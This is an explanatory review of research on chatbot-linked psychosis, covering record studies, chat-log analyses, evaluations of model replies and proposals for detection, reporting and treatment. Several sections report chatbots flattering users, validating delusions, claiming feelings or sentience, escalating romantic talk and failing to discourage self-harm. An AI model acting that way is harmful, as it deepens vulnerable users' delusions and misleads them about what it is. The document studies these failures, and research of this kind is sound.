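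An earlier Danish study used a similar method. Petrova (2026), in *AI and mental health*, describes how Sidse Godske Olsen, Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in the Central Denmark Region from September 2022 to June 2025. They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings that ChatGPT had suggested. They found 126 patients, 38 of whom had possibly come to harm. Delusions had worsened in 11 of the 38, the largest group. Others had become more suicidal or manic, or had used a chatbot to count calories obsessively.

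The Danish notes also describe 32 patients who used chatbots constructively, to learn about their symptoms, talk through problems or have company, nearly as many as the 38 with possible harm. Loneliness and a wish to be understood therefore lead some patients to use chatbots in ways their doctors saw as helpful, so the article's second pathway needs another factor, such as uncritical agreement, to explain why others get worse. Østergaard believes the study found only a small fraction of the harmful cases, because Danish psychiatrists don't routinely ask about chatbots. He may be right, but for the same reason the study would also have missed patients who used chatbots without trouble.

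### What users and chatbots wrote

A medical note contains at best a doctor's summary of what a patient said about a chatbot. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Jared Moore and colleagues obtained the full text of conversations, totalling 391,562 messages, from 19 people who had reported psychological harm or whose families had. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o. Google's Gemini 3 labelled the messages using 28 codes, such as romantic interest or suicidal thoughts. In a test sample, its labels matched the researchers' majority verdict 78% of the time.

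More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. All 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient, and in all but one of the logs the chatbot claimed to have feelings or otherwise implied it was sentient. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to do the same within the next three messages, and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply sentience.

These logs are the best evidence so far for the article's third pathway, though they put more emphasis on what the chatbot says. Hudon and Stip attribute the mistaken belief that a chatbot has feelings to a disturbance in the user's theory of mind. In the logs, the chatbots often claimed to have feelings, and a person can believe such a claim without having a disorder.

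The logs are also relevant to the second pathway. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Affection may keep people talking, but people who are already attached may also both talk longer and talk more about love. Moore and colleagues had no logs from healthy users for comparison and excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion, so they could not rule out that the same flattery appears in many harmless conversations.

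*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed a larger but less detailed set of accounts. These were 185 reports sent to the website of the Human Line, the support group that Allan Brooks helps to moderate. About half the writers described their own experience, and the rest were relatives, partners or friends. Clinicians judged that delusions were clearly present in 102 reports. In 50 of those, the chatbot had reportedly validated the person's beliefs, and in 47 the person believed that AI was conscious. Grandiose delusions outnumbered persecutory ones by 58 to 35, as one would expect if flattery influences what people become deluded about.

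These reports provide some support for the first pathway, since 57% mentioned isolation and 16% mentioned lost sleep. However, the form for relatives included a direct question about whether the person had become isolated, and nobody established whether the isolation or the heavy use came first.

The reports are harder to interpret on the fourth pathway. Only 5.9% mentioned an earlier psychotic disorder, but the form for relatives didn't ask about earlier diagnoses, so this figure is weak evidence that most of these people were not obviously vulnerable. Among those who wrote about themselves, 55% reported some psychiatric diagnosis and 8.4% reported a psychotic disorder, so many had been unwell before, though seldom with psychosis.

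Morrin and colleagues could not verify any of this, and they describe the results as an early signal that provides no evidence about prevalence or cause. Their evidence also overlaps with that of Moore and colleagues, who obtained some of their chat logs through the Human Line, so the same people may appear in both studies. The head of the Human Line co-wrote the survey paper, and two other authors have received OpenAI funding for unrelated research.

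### Why the rates can't be compared

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a 2026 case report, converts this into about 560,000 people a week. Bergson and colleagues write that their own figure of 0.013% "converges" with OpenAI's estimate, but the two figures measure different things.

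| Estimate | Who counts as a case | Out of whom | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: 0.07% | Users who show possible signs of psychosis or mania | Everyone using ChatGPT that week | One week |
| Bergson and colleagues: 0.013% | Patients with psychosis whose notes describe a chatbot making it worse | Everyone receiving mental health care at one centre | About 40 months |
| Danish records: about 0.02% | Patients whose notes suggest that a chatbot worsened their delusions | Psychiatric patients in one region | About 34 months |

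OpenAI's figure measures how often signs of illness appear in conversations, whatever caused the illness. It would be above zero even if chatbots were harmless, because people with psychosis use ChatGPT too. The hospital figures count a patient only if a clinician happened to record the patient's chatbot use and a researcher judged that use harmful. Their denominators also include patients without psychosis, so the share among patients with psychosis must be higher.

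OpenAI's estimate also depends on automated analysis, and small errors matter a lot when the condition being measured is so rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000 would produce a rate of 0.05% even if it found no one who was ill. Moore and colleagues found this kind of error when they read the 133 messages their software had flagged as expressing violent thoughts. They agreed with the software on only 82.

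### Cause or early symptom?

Case reports can describe the order of events in more detail than a keyword search. *You're Not Crazy* concerns a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania who became psychotic while using a chatbot. Østergaard described another patient without previous psychosis in an August 2026 preprint. In both cases the chatbot looks like a catalyst, whereas the Vanderbilt raters mostly saw amplifiers. The findings are compatible, because the raters also found three catalysts, and doctors tend to write up patients who surprise them. A person with no history of psychosis may still have been close to a first episode for other reasons. The woman in *You're Not Crazy* had been sleeping badly and was taking a prescribed stimulant, and either could have contributed.

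Drugs complicate other reports as well. In *Machine madness*, Caldwell and Ho (2025) describe AI psychosis alongside substance-induced psychosis, and the 2026 case report of manic psychosis also involved a substance. In such patients, the drug may cause the illness while the chatbot reinforces the delusions. This explanation is closer to Hudon and Stip's proposal than the phrase "AI-induced psychosis" is.

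The Vanderbilt numbers also make it easier to understand Torous's remark to the Harvard Gazette that the expected wave of patients never reached his clinic. Twenty-eight patients in about 40 months is roughly one every six weeks, in a system that treated more than 200,000 people. Most psychiatrists there could have gone years without seeing one. This is evidence against an epidemic among psychiatric patients, but it doesn't rule out milder cases that never reach a hospital.

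None of these studies shows whether heavy chatbot use causes the illness or the developing illness drives the heavy use. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a planned study with Stanford that will compare patients' chat logs with their psychiatric histories and treatment records. Dated messages could show whether the strange ideas came before or after the heavy use. But such a study starts with people who are already ill, and the first signs of psychosis may never appear in a chat.

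A prospective study would start earlier, by recruiting people at high risk of psychosis and recording their chatbot use, sleep and symptoms every week. Researchers could then check whether chatbot use tends to rise before symptoms do or after. Bergson and colleagues were still calling for prospective work in October 2026. Even a clear sequence would not show that one caused the other, because a bereavement or a new drug could increase both. To rule that out, researchers would have to run an experiment, for example by changing how much people use a chatbot or how it replies to them.

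## What did the article recommend, and what has been done?

The first of Hudon and Stip's five recommendations is for studies that follow people over time. These would test whether symptoms rise with the amount of chatbot use (a dose-response relationship) and would also measure stress. The data would come from two existing methods. In ecological momentary assessment, a phone prompts people several times a day to report how they feel. In digital phenotyping, the phone automatically records information such as hours of use and signs of lost sleep.

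Researchers could use daily records from a few hundred people at high risk of psychosis to see whether heavy chatbot use or symptoms came first, and how the two vary together from day to day. Every evening for a year, participants would rate how suspicious they had felt and how sure they were of any unusual belief, while an app logged how long they had talked to a chatbot and when they stopped. Researchers could then compare each person's days to see whether they are more suspicious after using a chatbot for two hours longer than usual the night before, and whether a suspicious day leads to a longer session that night. Family history and childhood trauma can't explain such differences, because they don't change from one day to the next. Lost sleep can, so the researchers would also have to look at long sessions followed by a normal night's sleep.

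Hudon and Stip hope such work will identify "thresholds of safe interaction". That seems optimistic if the threshold is a number of hours, since an hour discussing recipes is unlikely to have the same effect as an hour discussing a secret mission. Researchers would also need to know what the user and the chatbot wrote, and even that wouldn't be enough. Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026) point out in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that two people can type similar words in very different states of mind, and that some of the patients at highest risk say the least. They suggest asking people after a short conversation how certain they feel, whether they would consider evidence against their view, and how much they want to continue, and then checking how they sleep.

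Hudon and Stip also propose supervised experiments that compare chatbots set to different levels of sycophancy. Researchers could give half of a group of people on the edge of psychosis a less flattering chatbot than they already use, since giving them a highly flattering one would be unethical. In April 2026 this was still a proposal. The study planned by UCSF and Stanford instead looks back at people who are already ill.

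### Asking patients about chatbots

The article also recommends that clinicians ask about AI use at the first and later appointments, much as they ask about drugs or sleep. Routine questions would make hospital-record studies more complete. *Patients use AI-clinicians should ask how* (Saba and Weeks, 2026) made a similar case in *JAMA Psychiatry*, and *A new paper says mental health therapists should talk to patients* (Chatterjee, 2026) presented the idea to American radio listeners.

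Hudon and five Canadian colleagues have since written a guide to interviewing patients about their use of AI, *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI* (Hudon, Bhat and colleagues, 2026). They published it in September, and the Université de Montréal presented it to the public in October. AWARE is an acronym of the guide's five topics.

| Topic | Example of a question | What the answer may reveal |
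|---|---|---|
| AI use | Which tools do you use, and how often? | Long or exclusive use, or sharing of private information |
| Why | What does AI give you that other sources of help don't? | Loneliness, or a need for reassurance |
| Attachment | What is it like when you can't use it? | Emotional reliance, or a substitute for other people |
| Reality and risk | Have you used AI to work out what is real? | A chatbot's part in a delusion, or in a decision to stop treatment |
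| Effect on functioning | Has it changed your sleep? | Harm to daily life, or an improvement |

The questions are deliberately neutral. Hudon explained to St-Cyr-Leroux (2026), in *Quel rôle jouent les robots conversationnels dans votre santé mentale?*, that patients may find these conversations private or embarrassing, and that an accusing tone could lead them to hide their use. The guide also covers what to write down afterwards. A good note records the duration and purpose of use, and whether the patient's beliefs or treatment decisions have changed, because writing only that a patient "uses ChatGPT" doesn't help the next doctor much.

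Nobody has validated AWARE. Hudon and colleagues chose its five topics from their reading of the literature, without formally surveying clinicians or patients, and they state that it isn't a screening instrument. In the university's article, however, Hudon calls the approach *dépistage*, the French word for screening. A screening test should have known error rates, which AWARE lacks, so it is better understood as a teaching aid for interviewers. The team's advice is also more selective than the 2025 article's, and now leaves clinicians to judge how much to ask each patient.

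The guide's main weakness is that it relies on the patient's own account. A man whose chatbot has confirmed his belief that his neighbours are spying on him may honestly answer that it gives him accurate information. Asking him how the chatbot responded when he described his neighbours would probably reveal more, and reading part of the conversation with him might too.

### Safer replies

Hudon and Stip's third recommendation is to change how chatbots respond when a user seems distressed or deluded. They want the chatbot to treat uncertainty as normal, offer more than one interpretation, and encourage contact with other people. They also suggest that it use the guided questions of cognitive behavioural therapy for psychosis (CBTp) instead of agreeing unconditionally.

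ChatGPT was far from this standard in the summer of 2025. For *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* (2026), Shen, Hamati and colleagues wrote 79 messages that reflected symptoms such as paranoia, grandiosity and hallucinations, and matched each with an ordinary message of similar length and style. On 28 and 29 August they sent all 158 messages to three versions of ChatGPT: the free version, the older paid GPT-4o and the newer paid GPT-5. Clinicians who didn't know which version had replied rated the 474 answers as completely appropriate, somewhat appropriate or completely inappropriate.

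For the free version, the odds of a worse rating were about 26 times higher after a psychotic message than after an ordinary one, and for GPT-5 they were about nine times higher. A separate analysis of each version put the free version's figure at 43, which is why both 26 and 43 appear in news reports. The headline of Dolan (2026), *ChatGPT's free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately*, presents the odds ratio as a ratio of probabilities, which exaggerates the difference. Suppose 5% of replies to ordinary messages were poor, which is odds of 1 to 19. Odds 26 times higher would be 26 to 19, or 58% of replies, which is alarming but about 12 times the original rate.

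Amandeep Jutla, one of the researchers, told Dolan that they had found no real difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, found one when they tested whole conversations. Another chatbot, Kimi K2, played a user drawn to conspiracies, psychotic ideas or fringe science. Research assistants copied its messages into ChatGPT and scored the replies over 20 turns. They ran 14 scenarios with each model in both the ordinary ChatGPT interface and the programming interface that most researchers use, for a total of 56 conversations.

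In the ordinary interface, GPT-4o scored three times as high as GPT-5 for harmful behaviour such as flattery and reinforcing delusions. The two models suggested outside help about equally often, GPT-4o mostly near the start of the conversation and GPT-5 more as it went on. GPT-5 still flattered the user nearly once per reply. It also did not always question implausible claims. When the simulated user reported riding in an ambulance and then arriving at hospital, apparently while still typing, GPT-5 responded encouragingly and carried on.

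The same study gives a reason to distrust any single score. When tested through the programming interface, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour in August 2025, but by early October the ratio had roughly reversed. OpenAI launched an updated version of GPT-5 on 3 October, which may explain the change. Anyone who used "GPT-5" that autumn could therefore have seen quite different behaviour at different times.

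Conversations with simulated users are less messy than those with real ones. For *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) used 589 excerpts from real conversations by 18 people who had reported psychological harm. The excerpts came from the same collection of logs that Moore's team had analysed earlier. They gave each newer model a conversation up to one of the user's messages, had it write the next reply, and used GPT-5.1 to check that reply for 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or discouraging self-harm.

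The original chatbots had promoted delusions in 86.2% of the replies tested for this, compared with 15.6% for GPT-5.4. Part of the difference arose because the researchers had selected conversations that went badly. When GPT-4o, which wrote most of the original replies, was given the same conversations again, it promoted delusions in only 50.3% of its replies. GPT-5.4's rate is still much lower than that, which is the fairer comparison. Other developers' models varied widely, and newer or larger ones weren't reliably better. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro promoted delusions in 64.1% of its replies.

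A chatbot that rarely promotes delusions can still be unsafe. Qwen3.5-9B, a small Chinese model, rarely endorsed a delusion, but it discouraged violence or self-harm in only 5% of the relevant replies, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.4. When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages to the conversation, failures to discourage self-harm rose from 30% to 41.1%. Most tests use much shorter conversations, so they probably make the models look safer than they are.

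One experiment comes close to testing the article's own proposal. In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) simulated 4,200 conversations with users in growing distress, only some of whom also had a delusion. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the delusion in fewer than 5% of replies. Llama-3.3-70B, whose weights are public, did so in 41%, and three smaller public models did so in more than half. The public models could recognise the user's distress when asked to, but the smaller ones were much less likely to suggest help when the distress came with a delusion.

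The researchers then tried several remedies on the four weaker models. Telling a model to assess the user's distress before replying didn't reduce its agreement with delusions. It helped to have the model first judge whether the user was deluded and then write itself advice on how to respond. This supports Hudon and Stip's view that a chatbot should respond differently to delusional content. But the researchers tested what chatbots write, and no one with delusions took part.

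Developers now run their own tests. By November 2025, OpenAI had added emotional reliance and signs of delusions, psychosis and mania to the checks it makes before releasing a model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety report from August, gives results from long conversations with simulated users who try to provoke bad replies. In the mental health test, 98.1% of the new model's messages complied with company policy, about the same as its predecessor's 99.1%. On self-harm, compliance fell from 96.7% to 90.1%. OpenAI still released the model because trials with real users had shown no increase in bad replies, and it promised to investigate the discrepancy.

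A per-message violation rate can make a model look safer than it is in long conversations. If each reply had an independent 1.9% chance of breaking the policy, a conversation with 50 replies would have a 62% chance of containing at least one violation. Violations probably cluster, so the true figure for this deliberately difficult test is likely to be lower. Even so, a score per conversation would be more informative. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was safer than GPT-5.6 on difficult requests, including cases where the danger emerges only from the wider context.

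### Red flags and false alarms

Hudon and Stip also propose "red-flag algorithms" that would detect when users grow more convinced of their beliefs, talk as if everything refers to them, or believe too strongly in the chatbot's humanity. This is difficult because psychosis is rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users, or 700 in a million, show signs of psychosis or mania.

A detector with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity would find 99% of those affected and correctly ignore 99% of everyone else. It would find 693 of the 700 people affected, but it would also wrongly flag 9,993 of the other 999,300. Only 693 of its 10,686 flags, or about 6.5%, would be right.

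| Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 630 | 99,930 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 99% | 693 | 9,993 | 6.5% |
| 99% | 99.9% | 693 | 999 | 41% |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so the middle row would mean about eight million false flags a week. Existing detectors may be much worse. When Aquilina and colleagues had the weaker models judge whether a user was deluded, one wrongly flagged 62% of messages from users who were only distressed, and another missed 80% of delusional messages. Purpose-built detectors should do better, but even 99% would be hard to reach because clinicians can disagree about who is deluded.

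A company's response to a flag should depend on how much harm it would do if the flag were wrong, and in the middle row about 14 flags are wrong for every one that is right. A gentle prompt is reasonable at that rate. If a novelist drafting a cult leader's sermon is asked what else might explain these signs, the novelist loses a few seconds. Calling the police or locking the account would be indefensible, because 14 people would suffer it for no reason for every person who is ill. It could also harm the person who is ill, since someone who believes that hidden powers are watching would see it as proof.

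Even a flat refusal to continue may do harm. Morrin and colleagues compare it to a therapist walking out when the conversation gets difficult, and cite research linking therapy that ends too early to worse outcomes. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove any particular chatbot rule is harmful. Too many interruptions could also drive users away, perhaps to a chatbot with fewer safeguards.

A company could use a flag to trigger a second check before doing anything more intrusive. If that check were equally accurate and made independent errors, 686 people who are ill and about 100 who are not would remain flagged, and 87% of the flags would be right. The errors are unlikely to be independent, though, because if one detector wrongly flags a sermon, the next probably will too. Looking for change over several weeks would help more, because a delusion tends to take over, while a novelist's characters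 come and go.

That would reduce privacy, because a company can only notice that someone's conviction is rising if it keeps and compares intimate conversations, including those of the 999,300 people who are not ill. Each flag is also a guess about a person's mental health, which could leak or end up in a court case. Hudon and Stip want to protect privacy and autonomy, but they don't explain how a system that tracks people's beliefs would do so. A gentle response avoids much of the problem because it needs no lasting record. If asking a good question has almost no downside, a chatbot can ask it of anyone who describes an extraordinary discovery, without first deciding who is ill.

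The article warns against treating normal attachment to technology as illness, which is hard to reconcile with an algorithm for detecting "excessive anthropomorphism", because plenty of people thank a chatbot or give it a name. According to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Even a perfect detector of attachment would therefore flag more than twice as many people as show signs of psychosis or mania. Hudon and Stip suggest a better criterion when they describe a user for whom the chatbot has become the main judge of what is real. That would include someone who asks a chatbot whether his daughter is an impostor and believes its answer over hers, but not a widower who says goodnight to his chatbot.

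### Reporting harm

The fourth recommendation is a reporting system modelled on pharmacovigilance. In pharmacovigilance, a doctor who suspects that a medicine has harmed a patient can report it without proof. Regulators pool the reports and look for harms reported unusually often with one drug. Researchers can't use the reports to work out how common a harm is, because nobody knows how many cases went unreported, but they can use them to decide which possible harms to investigate.

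A report about a chatbot would need to give the product, the model version, the dates and the hours of use, much as a drug report gives the drug's name and dose. It should also record the patient's sleep, any drugs taken and earlier illness. The version is essential, given how much GPT-5 changed in two months. Patients seldom know which version they used, so the company would have to supply it.

The existing registers don't work this way. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's register draw heavily on the press, which tends to favor dramatic cases. The Human Line collects accounts directly from users and families, but no clinician examines them. Morrin and colleagues propose that clinicians file brief reports of suspected cases and invite patients to donate their transcripts. Researchers could then link the transcripts to later hospital admissions and medication changes.

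The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, including serious harm to a person's health, to the European Commission's AI Office. California's Senate Bill 243, signed in October 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to report each year, from July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services. The Californian requirement concerns suicidal thoughts rather than delusions. Neither law creates a channel for psychiatrists to report suspected cases, as the article recommends.

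Lawsuits and political pressure have moved faster. *DelusionEval* reports that plaintiffs have alleged that GPT-4o intensified delusions and suicidal thinking, that 42 American states have demanded that companies guard against "delusional outputs", and that Congress held five hearings in 2025 on chatbots and mental health. Such actions can force a company to disclose documents or change a product. But a complaint gives one side's account of a single case, and a settlement may end the case before a court decides what happened. A reporting system would also include patients who recovered and took no legal action.

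### Environmental cognitive remediation

The last and least developed of the five recommendations is a new treatment, an environmental version of cognitive remediation. Ordinary cognitive remediation trains abilities such as attention and memory, which schizophrenia often impairs. The environmental version would train people to deal with chatbots and similar technology. They would practise telling human from machine communication and noticing when a message is meant to persuade them or seems to have a special personal meaning. They would also gradually return to offline activities, set routines for using their devices, and join groups that teach people to notice their own habits of thought. Hudon and Stip suggest the treatment for both prevention and recovery.

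Hudon and Stip cite no trial of the proposed treatment. Practice at telling people from machines would add little for users who already know that ChatGPT is a machine. The group sessions and offline activities could do more, since they address isolation and lost sleep. But they would make the treatment hard to evaluate, because patients might improve just from spending time with other people.

A fair trial would therefore have to give the comparison group as much company as the programme group. Researchers could recruit heavy chatbot users who have had a first episode of psychosis and randomly assign them to the new programme or to an ordinary activity group that meets equally often. After six months, assessors who didn't know each person's group would measure conviction in unusual beliefs, sleep, social contact and relapse. If both groups improved equally, the training about chatbots would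 have added nothing, and an ordinary activity group, such as a walking club, would cost less.
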